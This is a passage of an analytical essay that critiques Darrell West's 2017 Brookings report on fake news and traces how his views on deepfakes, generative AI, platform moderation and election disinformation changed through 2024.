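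The German law also could not have inspired West's Egyptian and Indonesian examples, which date from December 2016 and January 2017. The digital rights group EFF argues that the law helped legitimize censorship abroad, but accepts that governments such as Turkey's and Russia's had restricted speech long before it. Some governments would surely have passed their laws anyway.

The Malaysian case supports West's position because it suggests that careful drafting doesn't solve the problem. A minister can still cite a narrow law as if it were a broad one. But the same reasoning would count against almost any restriction on speech, including ordinary defamation law, so it can't decide the question alone. According to The Future of Free Speech (2023), the German government has since announced that it would repeal the act because the EU's Digital Services Act largely overrides it.

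### Facebook's money

Brookings acknowledges Facebook's support at the end of the report but doesn't give the amount or say whether Facebook saw a draft. The conflict of interest is obvious, since Facebook was paying for a report that advised governments against laws like Germany's, which threatened the company with fines. A funder can influence research without dictating its conclusions. It can support authors who already agree with it, and authors may avoid subjects that would annoy it.

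West left Wheeler's criticism of the platforms' own software out of his account of amplification, which is more suspicious than his advice on liability. He cites a paper by Facebook employees for his account of fake news and disinformation campaigns. He did make demands of technology companies, but they would have required little change from Facebook, which already had "disputed" labels and a real-name policy, and which West himself credits with making fake news less profitable.

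Several facts weigh against the suspicion that Facebook's funding shaped the report. Brookings disclosed the funding and states that the conclusions are West's alone. It had also published Wheeler's attack on the platforms on its website seven weeks earlier, so it wasn't protecting Facebook from criticism. West overstated the reach of Russian posts, which made Facebook look worse than the evidence justified. Facebook's support for the report also can't explain why ARTICLE 19 had warned in September 2017 that the German law would undermine free expression and set a dangerous example.

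The companies' other spending raised similar worries. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Facebook and Google had given or promised a combined $600 million for journalism between 2017 and early 2018, and that some observers feared conflicts of interest at news organizations. Those observers were not discussing West, and there is no evidence that Facebook changed anything in his report. His case against liability can be checked against other sources and partly holds up, but readers have more reason to be wary of what he left out about ranking.

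### Real names

West's support for real-name registration, which requires users to give the platform their true identity, is harder to defend. He argues that people behave worse when they expect to stay anonymous. The only research he cites for this is an article by Zhixiong Liao on the economics of internet regulation in China. That is an odd source for a report that warns against authoritarian censorship, because China's government censors the internet and requires users to register their identities.

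West also quotes Justice Louis Brandeis on sunshine as "the best of disinfectants", citing a quotations website. Brandeis wanted bankers to disclose their commissions to investors, which is different from requiring private citizens to register their names. Registration might reveal those names only to the platform anyway, not to other users.

West's report doesn't mention South Korea's experience with compulsory registration. From 2007, large South Korean websites had to verify people's identities before letting them post. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, which showed the danger of storing such records. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in August 2012, five years before the report came out. The court found no significant fall in illegal posts and noted that users had moved to foreign websites, which the rule didn't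 cover.

Facebook's real-name policy hadn't kept out the Internet Research Agency, but it had caused trouble for an Egyptian activist. In November 2010 Facebook took down "We Are All Khaled Said", a page protesting police brutality, because Wael Ghonim was running it under a false name. The page came back after someone else agreed to run it under a real one. Two months later the page helped start the protests that brought down President Hosni Mubarak, and security forces held Ghonim for 11 days.

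Although West was asking companies, not governments, to collect names, a government can order a company to hand over what it holds. Kyrgyzstan's 2020 bill would have required platforms to store user data and share it on request. Even Germany's safeguards changed quickly. Under the Bundestag's 2017 act, people who wanted to identify a user in order to sue needed a court order. Mchangama and Alkiviadou report that in June 2020 parliament passed a bill requiring platforms to send certain criminal posts, along with the user's IP address, to the federal police.

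West's support for registration conflicts with his argument against liability. He opposes liability partly because it might make people hesitate to share political opinions, and registration could have the same effect. He also recommends action against fake accounts, which is easier to reconcile with free expression because platforms can look for accounts that behave alike or post on a schedule without asking everyone for identification.

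### Two other reports from the period

A few months before West's report, Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan rejected the term "fake news" in *Information Disorder* (2017), a study for the Council of Europe. They thought it was too vague for the range of material involved, and politicians were using it to attack news organizations they disliked. They divided the material into misinformation, which is false but not meant to harm; disinformation, which is false and meant to harm; and malinformation, which is genuine but used to harm.

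Their terms fit some of West's material better than his own do. Someone who invented Pizzagate to damage Clinton was spreading disinformation, while a frightened believer who shared it was spreading misinformation. Hacked emails, which West's report doesn't discuss, can be malinformation. Distinguishing these cases by intent also raises another difficulty for platform liability, because a platform can see what a user posted but often can't tell why.

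West's own examples gave him good reason to drop the term "fake news", and others were also coming to doubt it. Data & Society's *Dead Reckoning* (2018), published two months after his report, examined the term's contested, partisan meanings. Roudik and colleagues note that the British government tries to avoid it.

*Democracy is at risk from the relentless targeting of citizens with disinformation* (2019) presents the conclusions of a British House of Commons committee that began its inquiry in September 2017. The committee also asked far more of government than West did. It declared that self-regulation had failed and wanted a code of conduct "written into law by Parliament" and overseen by an independent regulator, which West's plan lacked.

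A legal code could require complaints procedures, published data or access for researchers, rather than punish a platform for each false post. West's first two premises would count much less against such a code. The danger of setting a precedent would remain, and Mchangama and Fiss included Britain's plans in their study of laws that resemble Germany's. But West mainly argues against holding companies responsible for what their users say. His argument gives governments little reason to avoid rules about how companies run their services, and he later supported some legal remedies.

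## Did the report anticipate generative AI, and how has West's advice changed?

The December 2017 report mentions neither deepfakes nor artificial intelligence. It comes closest when West cites research on social bots that could hold conversations, comment on people's posts and answer their questions, and when he mentions StopFake's checks for manipulated pictures. He focuses on how bots spread a story and doesn't consider that software might write the story or make the pictures. The hoax detectors he recommends use machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples, but he calls them algorithms and doesn't ask whether similar methods could produce hoaxes.

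It would be unfair to blame West for not anticipating deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that show people doing or saying things they did not. The press began covering them around December 2017, the month the report came out. At the end of July 2019, Merriam-Webster was still only "watching" the word, host Fred Dews said on a Brookings podcast (2019). Dews didn't think anyone had used deepfakes in the 2016 or 2018 US elections. His guest, the engineering professor John Villasenor, said the tools had become much easier to get since 2016.

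Within a year of West's report, though, Brookings' *What do Russian disinformation campaigns look like* (2018) predicted that AI would probably strengthen the tools of political warfare in the next 12 to 16 months, and that people would soon be unable to tell automated accounts from human ones.

### West's first warnings about deepfakes

By the summer of 2019, West was writing about deepfakes in Brookings' *Digital threats to campaign 2020*. He asked readers to imagine a friend sending them a realistic image of Kamala Harris, then a senator, undressing. He also described a real app, DeepNude, which used AI trained on 10,000 photographs to make fake nude pictures of women. Its developer withdrew it within days of putting it on sale for $50, but other programmers copied it. SecurityWeek quoted West's warning that people might use such fakes to discredit women and minority candidates.

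His other example did not require AI. Someone had slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, which made her look confused or drunk. Facebook labelled the video as fake but left it up. West had recommended such labels in 2017, though not as the only remedy. He now cited Facebook's decision as evidence that platforms were reluctant to police themselves.

He also wrote that the United States should reconsider its "generally libertarian stance towards technology regulation". He pointed to a new Virginia law against distributing fake nude images of real people without their consent, and wanted other places to penalize anyone "producing or transmitting" abusive images. This is much narrower than making platforms liable for misinformation, although "transmitting" could cover platforms and West doesn't say whether he meant it to. Still, he was moving towards regulation more than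 three years before ChatGPT made generative AI popular.

In the August 2019 Brookings podcast *Protecting American elections from foreign interference*, West put more weight on polarization than he had in 2017. He argued that people who see their opponents as enemies readily believe false information that confirms their low opinion of them. He also praised European countries that found fake sites quickly and got platforms to take down the accounts.

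Villasenor extended the argument about polarization two weeks later. A deepfake can succeed without fooling most of its viewers, because it only has to hurt a candidate's standing with enough voters to matter. Partisans may even share a video they know is fake, in which case a perfect detector would solve only part of the problem.

### Predictions for the 2024 election

In May 2023 West turned to generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, in a Brookings essay titled *How AI will transform the 2024 elections*. The essay was prompted by a video that the Republican National Committee released just after President Biden announced his re-election campaign. The video used AI-generated images to show a dystopian future under Biden. West made four main claims about what would follow.

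The first was that campaigns would respond to events in minutes, because AI could plan a line of attack and produce a speech, joke or video without expensive consultants. His evidence was weak, because he inferred from the timing of the Republican video that the party had simply asked a tool to make it. Biden's announcement was widely expected, so the party could have prepared the video in advance.

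West also expected more precise targeting. In an April 2023 poll, 43 percent of voters supported Biden, 41 percent Trump and 10 percent someone else, with only 6 percent undecided. Campaigns could use commercial data on what people read, watched and bought to find the undecided voters, then use AI to give each group the message most likely to persuade it. This assumes that tailored messages persuade people much better than ordinary ones, but West cites no experiment showing this.

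West's prediction that AI would "democratize disinformation" was better supported, since people no longer needed technical skills or a job at a troll farm to make convincing fakes. His colleague Nicol Turner Lee gave an example in Brookings' *How do artificial intelligence and disinformation impact elections* (2024), a podcast on which West also appeared. Her 17-year-old daughter got her to say "hi", and soon a fake of her voice was excusing the girl from school. Turner Lee also described the fake Biden voice that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary.

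Finally, West claimed that voters had little legal protection. No one had to disclose using generative AI in a campaign video, and judges had long upheld candidates' right to say false things. He praised the Republicans for disclosing it voluntarily but doubted that others would. He was more careful than the essay's title suggests, acknowledging that the effect of all this on the election was uncertain.

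### *Lies that Kill*

West's 2024 book with Brookings senior fellow Elaine Kamarck, *Lies that Kill: A Citizen's Guide to Disinformation*, covers elections, public health, climate change and race relations. When they presented it that September at a Brookings event, *Strategies for people to protect themselves from disinformation* (2024), West said that generative AI had made fakes cheaper and easier to produce, but that the book's two distinctive subjects were the money in disinformation and the organized networks that spread it.

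People made money from disinformation long before generative AI. West cited research by the economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt on the Ku Klux Klan, which took in $25 million in 1924, or more than $300 million in today's money. The Klan charged its members fees, required them to buy official robes, and also sold life insurance and dry cleaning. Kamarck's modern example was Alex Jones, the broadcaster who told his audience that a massacre at a Connecticut elementary school had been staged with actors. The parents of the murdered children sued him, and evidence from the case showed how much money such lies can make.

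These examples show a weakness in West's 2017 plan to cut off advertising income from hoaxes. He later pointed out that hoaxes can also make money from subscriptions and merchandise. A site that sells T-shirts, for example, can therefore survive without an advertising network.

The book's emphasis on networks also fills a gap in the 2017 report, which named no organizer behind Pizzagate. West now traced the story to 4chan, an online forum, rather than to Twitter. Users there had read "cheese pizza" in hacked Democratic emails as code for child pornography. He gave a similar account of the 2024 rumour that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating cats and dogs, which, like Pizzagate, did not depend on AI. One person made an almost random comment, someone else amplified it, and organized networks then used it against immigrants. By his account, the person who started it was embarrassed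 by the result.

### What changed between 2017 and 2024

Much of the 2024 advice would have fit in the 2017 report. The main differences are in detection, moderation and the law, and some of the boldest proposals came from Kamarck.

| Subject | West in 2017 | West and Kamarck in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Cut off advertising income from hoaxes | West: lies also earn money from subscriptions and merchandise |
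| Literacy | Fund teaching, above all for young people and new internet users | West: teach adults too. Kamarck: too early to know how well it works |
| Identity | Real-name registration | Kamarck: require it by law. West: watermarks that identify creators |
| Detection | Invest in automated detection | West: no reliable technology for spotting fake pictures and videos |
| Moderation | Flag false stories or show them to fewer people | West: platforms should do much more, as they did in 2020 |
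| Law | Don't make platforms liable for misinformation | West: apply existing law to online harm. Kamarck: audit companies and hold them responsible for damage |

Kamarck introduced real-name registration as something "we suggested", so West presumably still supported it, though he didn't argue for it at the event. She offered it as a way to take the profit out of disinformation. Her reasoning is hard to follow, because her main example of a profiteer was Alex Jones, who used his own name. Her other example was someone who threatens a member of Congress. Registration might help police find that person, but it carries the same privacy risks as before.

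West himself suggested watermarks in an August 2024 interview, CNN's *AI, Disinformation, and the 2024 Election*. He said that companies were starting to add them to images and videos so that people could identify the creator and hold that person accountable. This extends his earlier argument about accountability to images and videos. But a watermark can show that AI made an image without showing who asked for it, and people who want to deceive can use a tool that doesn't add one.

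West's loss of confidence in detection is less of a reversal than it looks, because in 2017 he was discussing programs that classified written statements and Facebook posts, while in 2024 he was talking about pictures and videos. His advice to the public was inconsistent. On CNN he told viewers to count the fingers in a suspicious image and look at how the head joined the neck. A month later he said that people would find it "almost impossible" to tell fake images from real ones. Turner Lee explained in October that advice like counting fingers was going out of date because AI used to be bad at hands but had improved.

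Kamarck's approach should last longer, because it doesn't depend on flaws in the picture. She wanted people to ask what would have to be true for a story to make sense. After the 2020 election, investigators in Arizona looked for bamboo in ballots because of a rumour that 40,000 of them had come from China, already marked for Biden. For the rumour to be true, the plotters would have needed the right names for every local office on the ballot and a way to get the ballots past election officials and observers from both parties.

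Senator Ben Cardin's experience, which West described on the October podcast, also supports this approach. Cardin took a call from someone impersonating Ukraine's former foreign minister in a convincing voice. They talked for a while before the caller's repeated leading questions about firing long-range missiles into Russia made him suspicious. Cardin chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and few voters know the subject of a fake as well as he knew this one.

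General suspicion is also a problem, because someone who has learned only that pictures can't be trusted has no good way to answer a false claim that a real picture is fake. As CNN's presenter noted, Trump claimed that Harris's campaign had used AI to fake the crowd at a Michigan rally, although photographs and videos from people who were there showed thousands of people.

### From warning about regulation to describing it with approval

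West's position on moderation did change. In the October podcast he said that most major platforms had removed blatantly false material in 2020 but had since cut staff and stepped back, because they didn't want to referee between Republicans and Democrats. He wanted them to do "a lot more". He did not repeat his 2017 worry that companies would remove lawful posts. The two positions are partly compatible, because a company can moderate voluntarily without government censorship. But he also warned that companies that didn't act responsibly should expect more government oversight, the kind of pressure he had worried about.

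West often described laws rather than proposing them. He told listeners that Congress was considering rules on disclosing AI in campaign advertisements and called Minnesota a leader in regulating harmful falsehoods. Kamarck said Minnesota could fine someone $10,000 for a deepfake that puts a politician's head on a nude body. West clearly welcomed these efforts, but he didn't endorse a particular bill.

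At the book launch, West endorsed using existing law. He argued that libel, defamation and consumer fraud laws already covered much of the harm, and that prosecutors mainly lacked the staff and skills to trace digital crimes. Kamarck also saw little need for new laws specific to AI. In 2019, Villasenor had similarly listed copyright, defamation and several other legal routes already open to deepfake victims.

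This works best when a lie harms an identifiable person or tricks someone into buying something. It works less well for the rumour about pets in Springfield, which was about a whole community, or for a false claim about how officials count votes. West had explained part of the difficulty in 2023, when he wrote that defamation suits against candidates were rare and needed wealthy claimants. In 2024 he said that people were exaggerating how far free speech protects disinformation. He wanted courts to apply existing limits on speech to online content, though those limits leave a great deal of political lying legal.

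West expected Congress to act "in the very near future". In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, without the consent of the people shown, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The law is closer to what West asked for in 2019 than to the campaign bills he described in 2024.

He also made a mistake about European law that resembles his earlier one about Germany's. He said that the EU, "most notably" in its AI legislation, could fine companies up to 6 percent of their global revenue if they allowed disinformation to spread. That maximum comes from the EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act. The maximums in its AI Act are 7 percent for banned uses of AI and 3 percent for most other violations. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce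 risks to elections, among other things. The EU can fine them for failing in such duties, but not simply because users post falsehoods. He had used Germany's law as a warning in 2017, but now he presented the EU's as a sign that governments were getting tougher.

West's interest in AI has since broadened. In September 2026 he hosted a Brookings podcast, *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them*, with Bill Galston, a Brookings colleague, and Tom Wheeler, whose "public interest algorithms" he had recommended in 2017. Hosting the discussion doesn't mean West endorses any of the proposals.

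### Did disinformation shape the 2024 election?

The Brennan Center's *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* recalls that 2024 began with bold predictions of the first AI election in the United States. Two days after the vote, West argued in Brookings' *How disinformation defined the 2024 election narrative* (2024) that false claims had affected how people saw the candidates and the main issues. He began with other reasons for Trump's victory, including inflation, border security and a feeling that the country was going in the wrong direction, and didn't say that false claims had decided the result.

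Even the weaker claim goes beyond his evidence. West writes that "polling data suggest" an effect, but he doesn't cite a poll that compares people who saw a false claim with similar people who didn't. He argues instead that voters held views at odds with official statistics, such as thinking badly of the economy when growth and employment figures were good. But people could have formed that view from their own grocery bills, since prices stay high after inflation slows. And some voters who believed false stories about Harris must have disliked her already, as we would expect from West's own account of polarization.

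West had been more cautious four weeks earlier. When the October podcast's host asked whether social scientists could determine how disinformation affected the 2016 or 2020 election, he said they lacked the data and measuring instruments to say definitively. He then said that large numbers of Americans, sometimes 30 to 50 percent, hold false beliefs. Those figures show that false beliefs are common, but not where they came from or whether they changed anyone's vote.

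West also gets a statistic wrong while correcting Trump on crime. He writes that native-born Americans commit crimes at three times the rate of immigrants, but the figures he gives are about 1,100 crimes per 100,000 native-born people, 800 for legal immigrants and 400 for undocumented immigrants. The native-born rate is therefore nearly three times the undocumented rate but less than one and a half times the rate for legal immigrants. The figures still support his broader point that immigrants had lower crime rates.

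The role of AI is even harder to establish. West's examples include the Springfield rumour, a false story about hurricane relief, a picture of Harris in a swimsuit hugging the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and a Russian video of a man pretending to be a Haitian immigrant voting twice in Georgia. He doesn't say that AI made any of them. The two rumours didn't need a picture, and someone could have filmed the video with an ordinary camera.

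Many of these examples also fall outside his 2017 definition of fake news, which covered outlets that pose as real media. He now gave politicians, internet celebrities, memes and mainstream news coverage a larger part in his account of amplification. This is an improvement on blaming bots, because a politician can find an audience without them. Trump, for example, wrote "I accept!" when he posted apparently fake pictures of Taylor Swift and her fans supporting him, as Brookings' *Foreign influence operations in the 2024 elections* describes.

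Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that fears about generative AI and elections have been overblown. They reason that changing people's votes is difficult, and that producing more false content doesn't give people more time to look at it. This directly challenges West's 2023 essay, which quickly concludes that cheaper production will lead to a greater effect on voters. Their argument doesn't prove that AI had no influence in 2024, and West could reply that even a small influence would be enough to change the result of a close election.

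That reply depends on how close the election is. In August 2024 West worried about a contest that came down to 50,000 votes in two or three states. Harris would have won the presidency with Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, but Trump's combined lead there was about 230,000 votes. An effect that large is possible, but West's evidence doesn't come close to showing one.

His 2019 warning about fake nude images has held up better. According to an analysis by the Munich Security Conference, sexually explicit images and videos of women made without their consent account for an estimated 90 percent of all deepfakes, and people increasingly use them to drive women out of politics and public life. A woman who decides not to run for office because of such pictures has been seriously harmed, even if no voter believed them.
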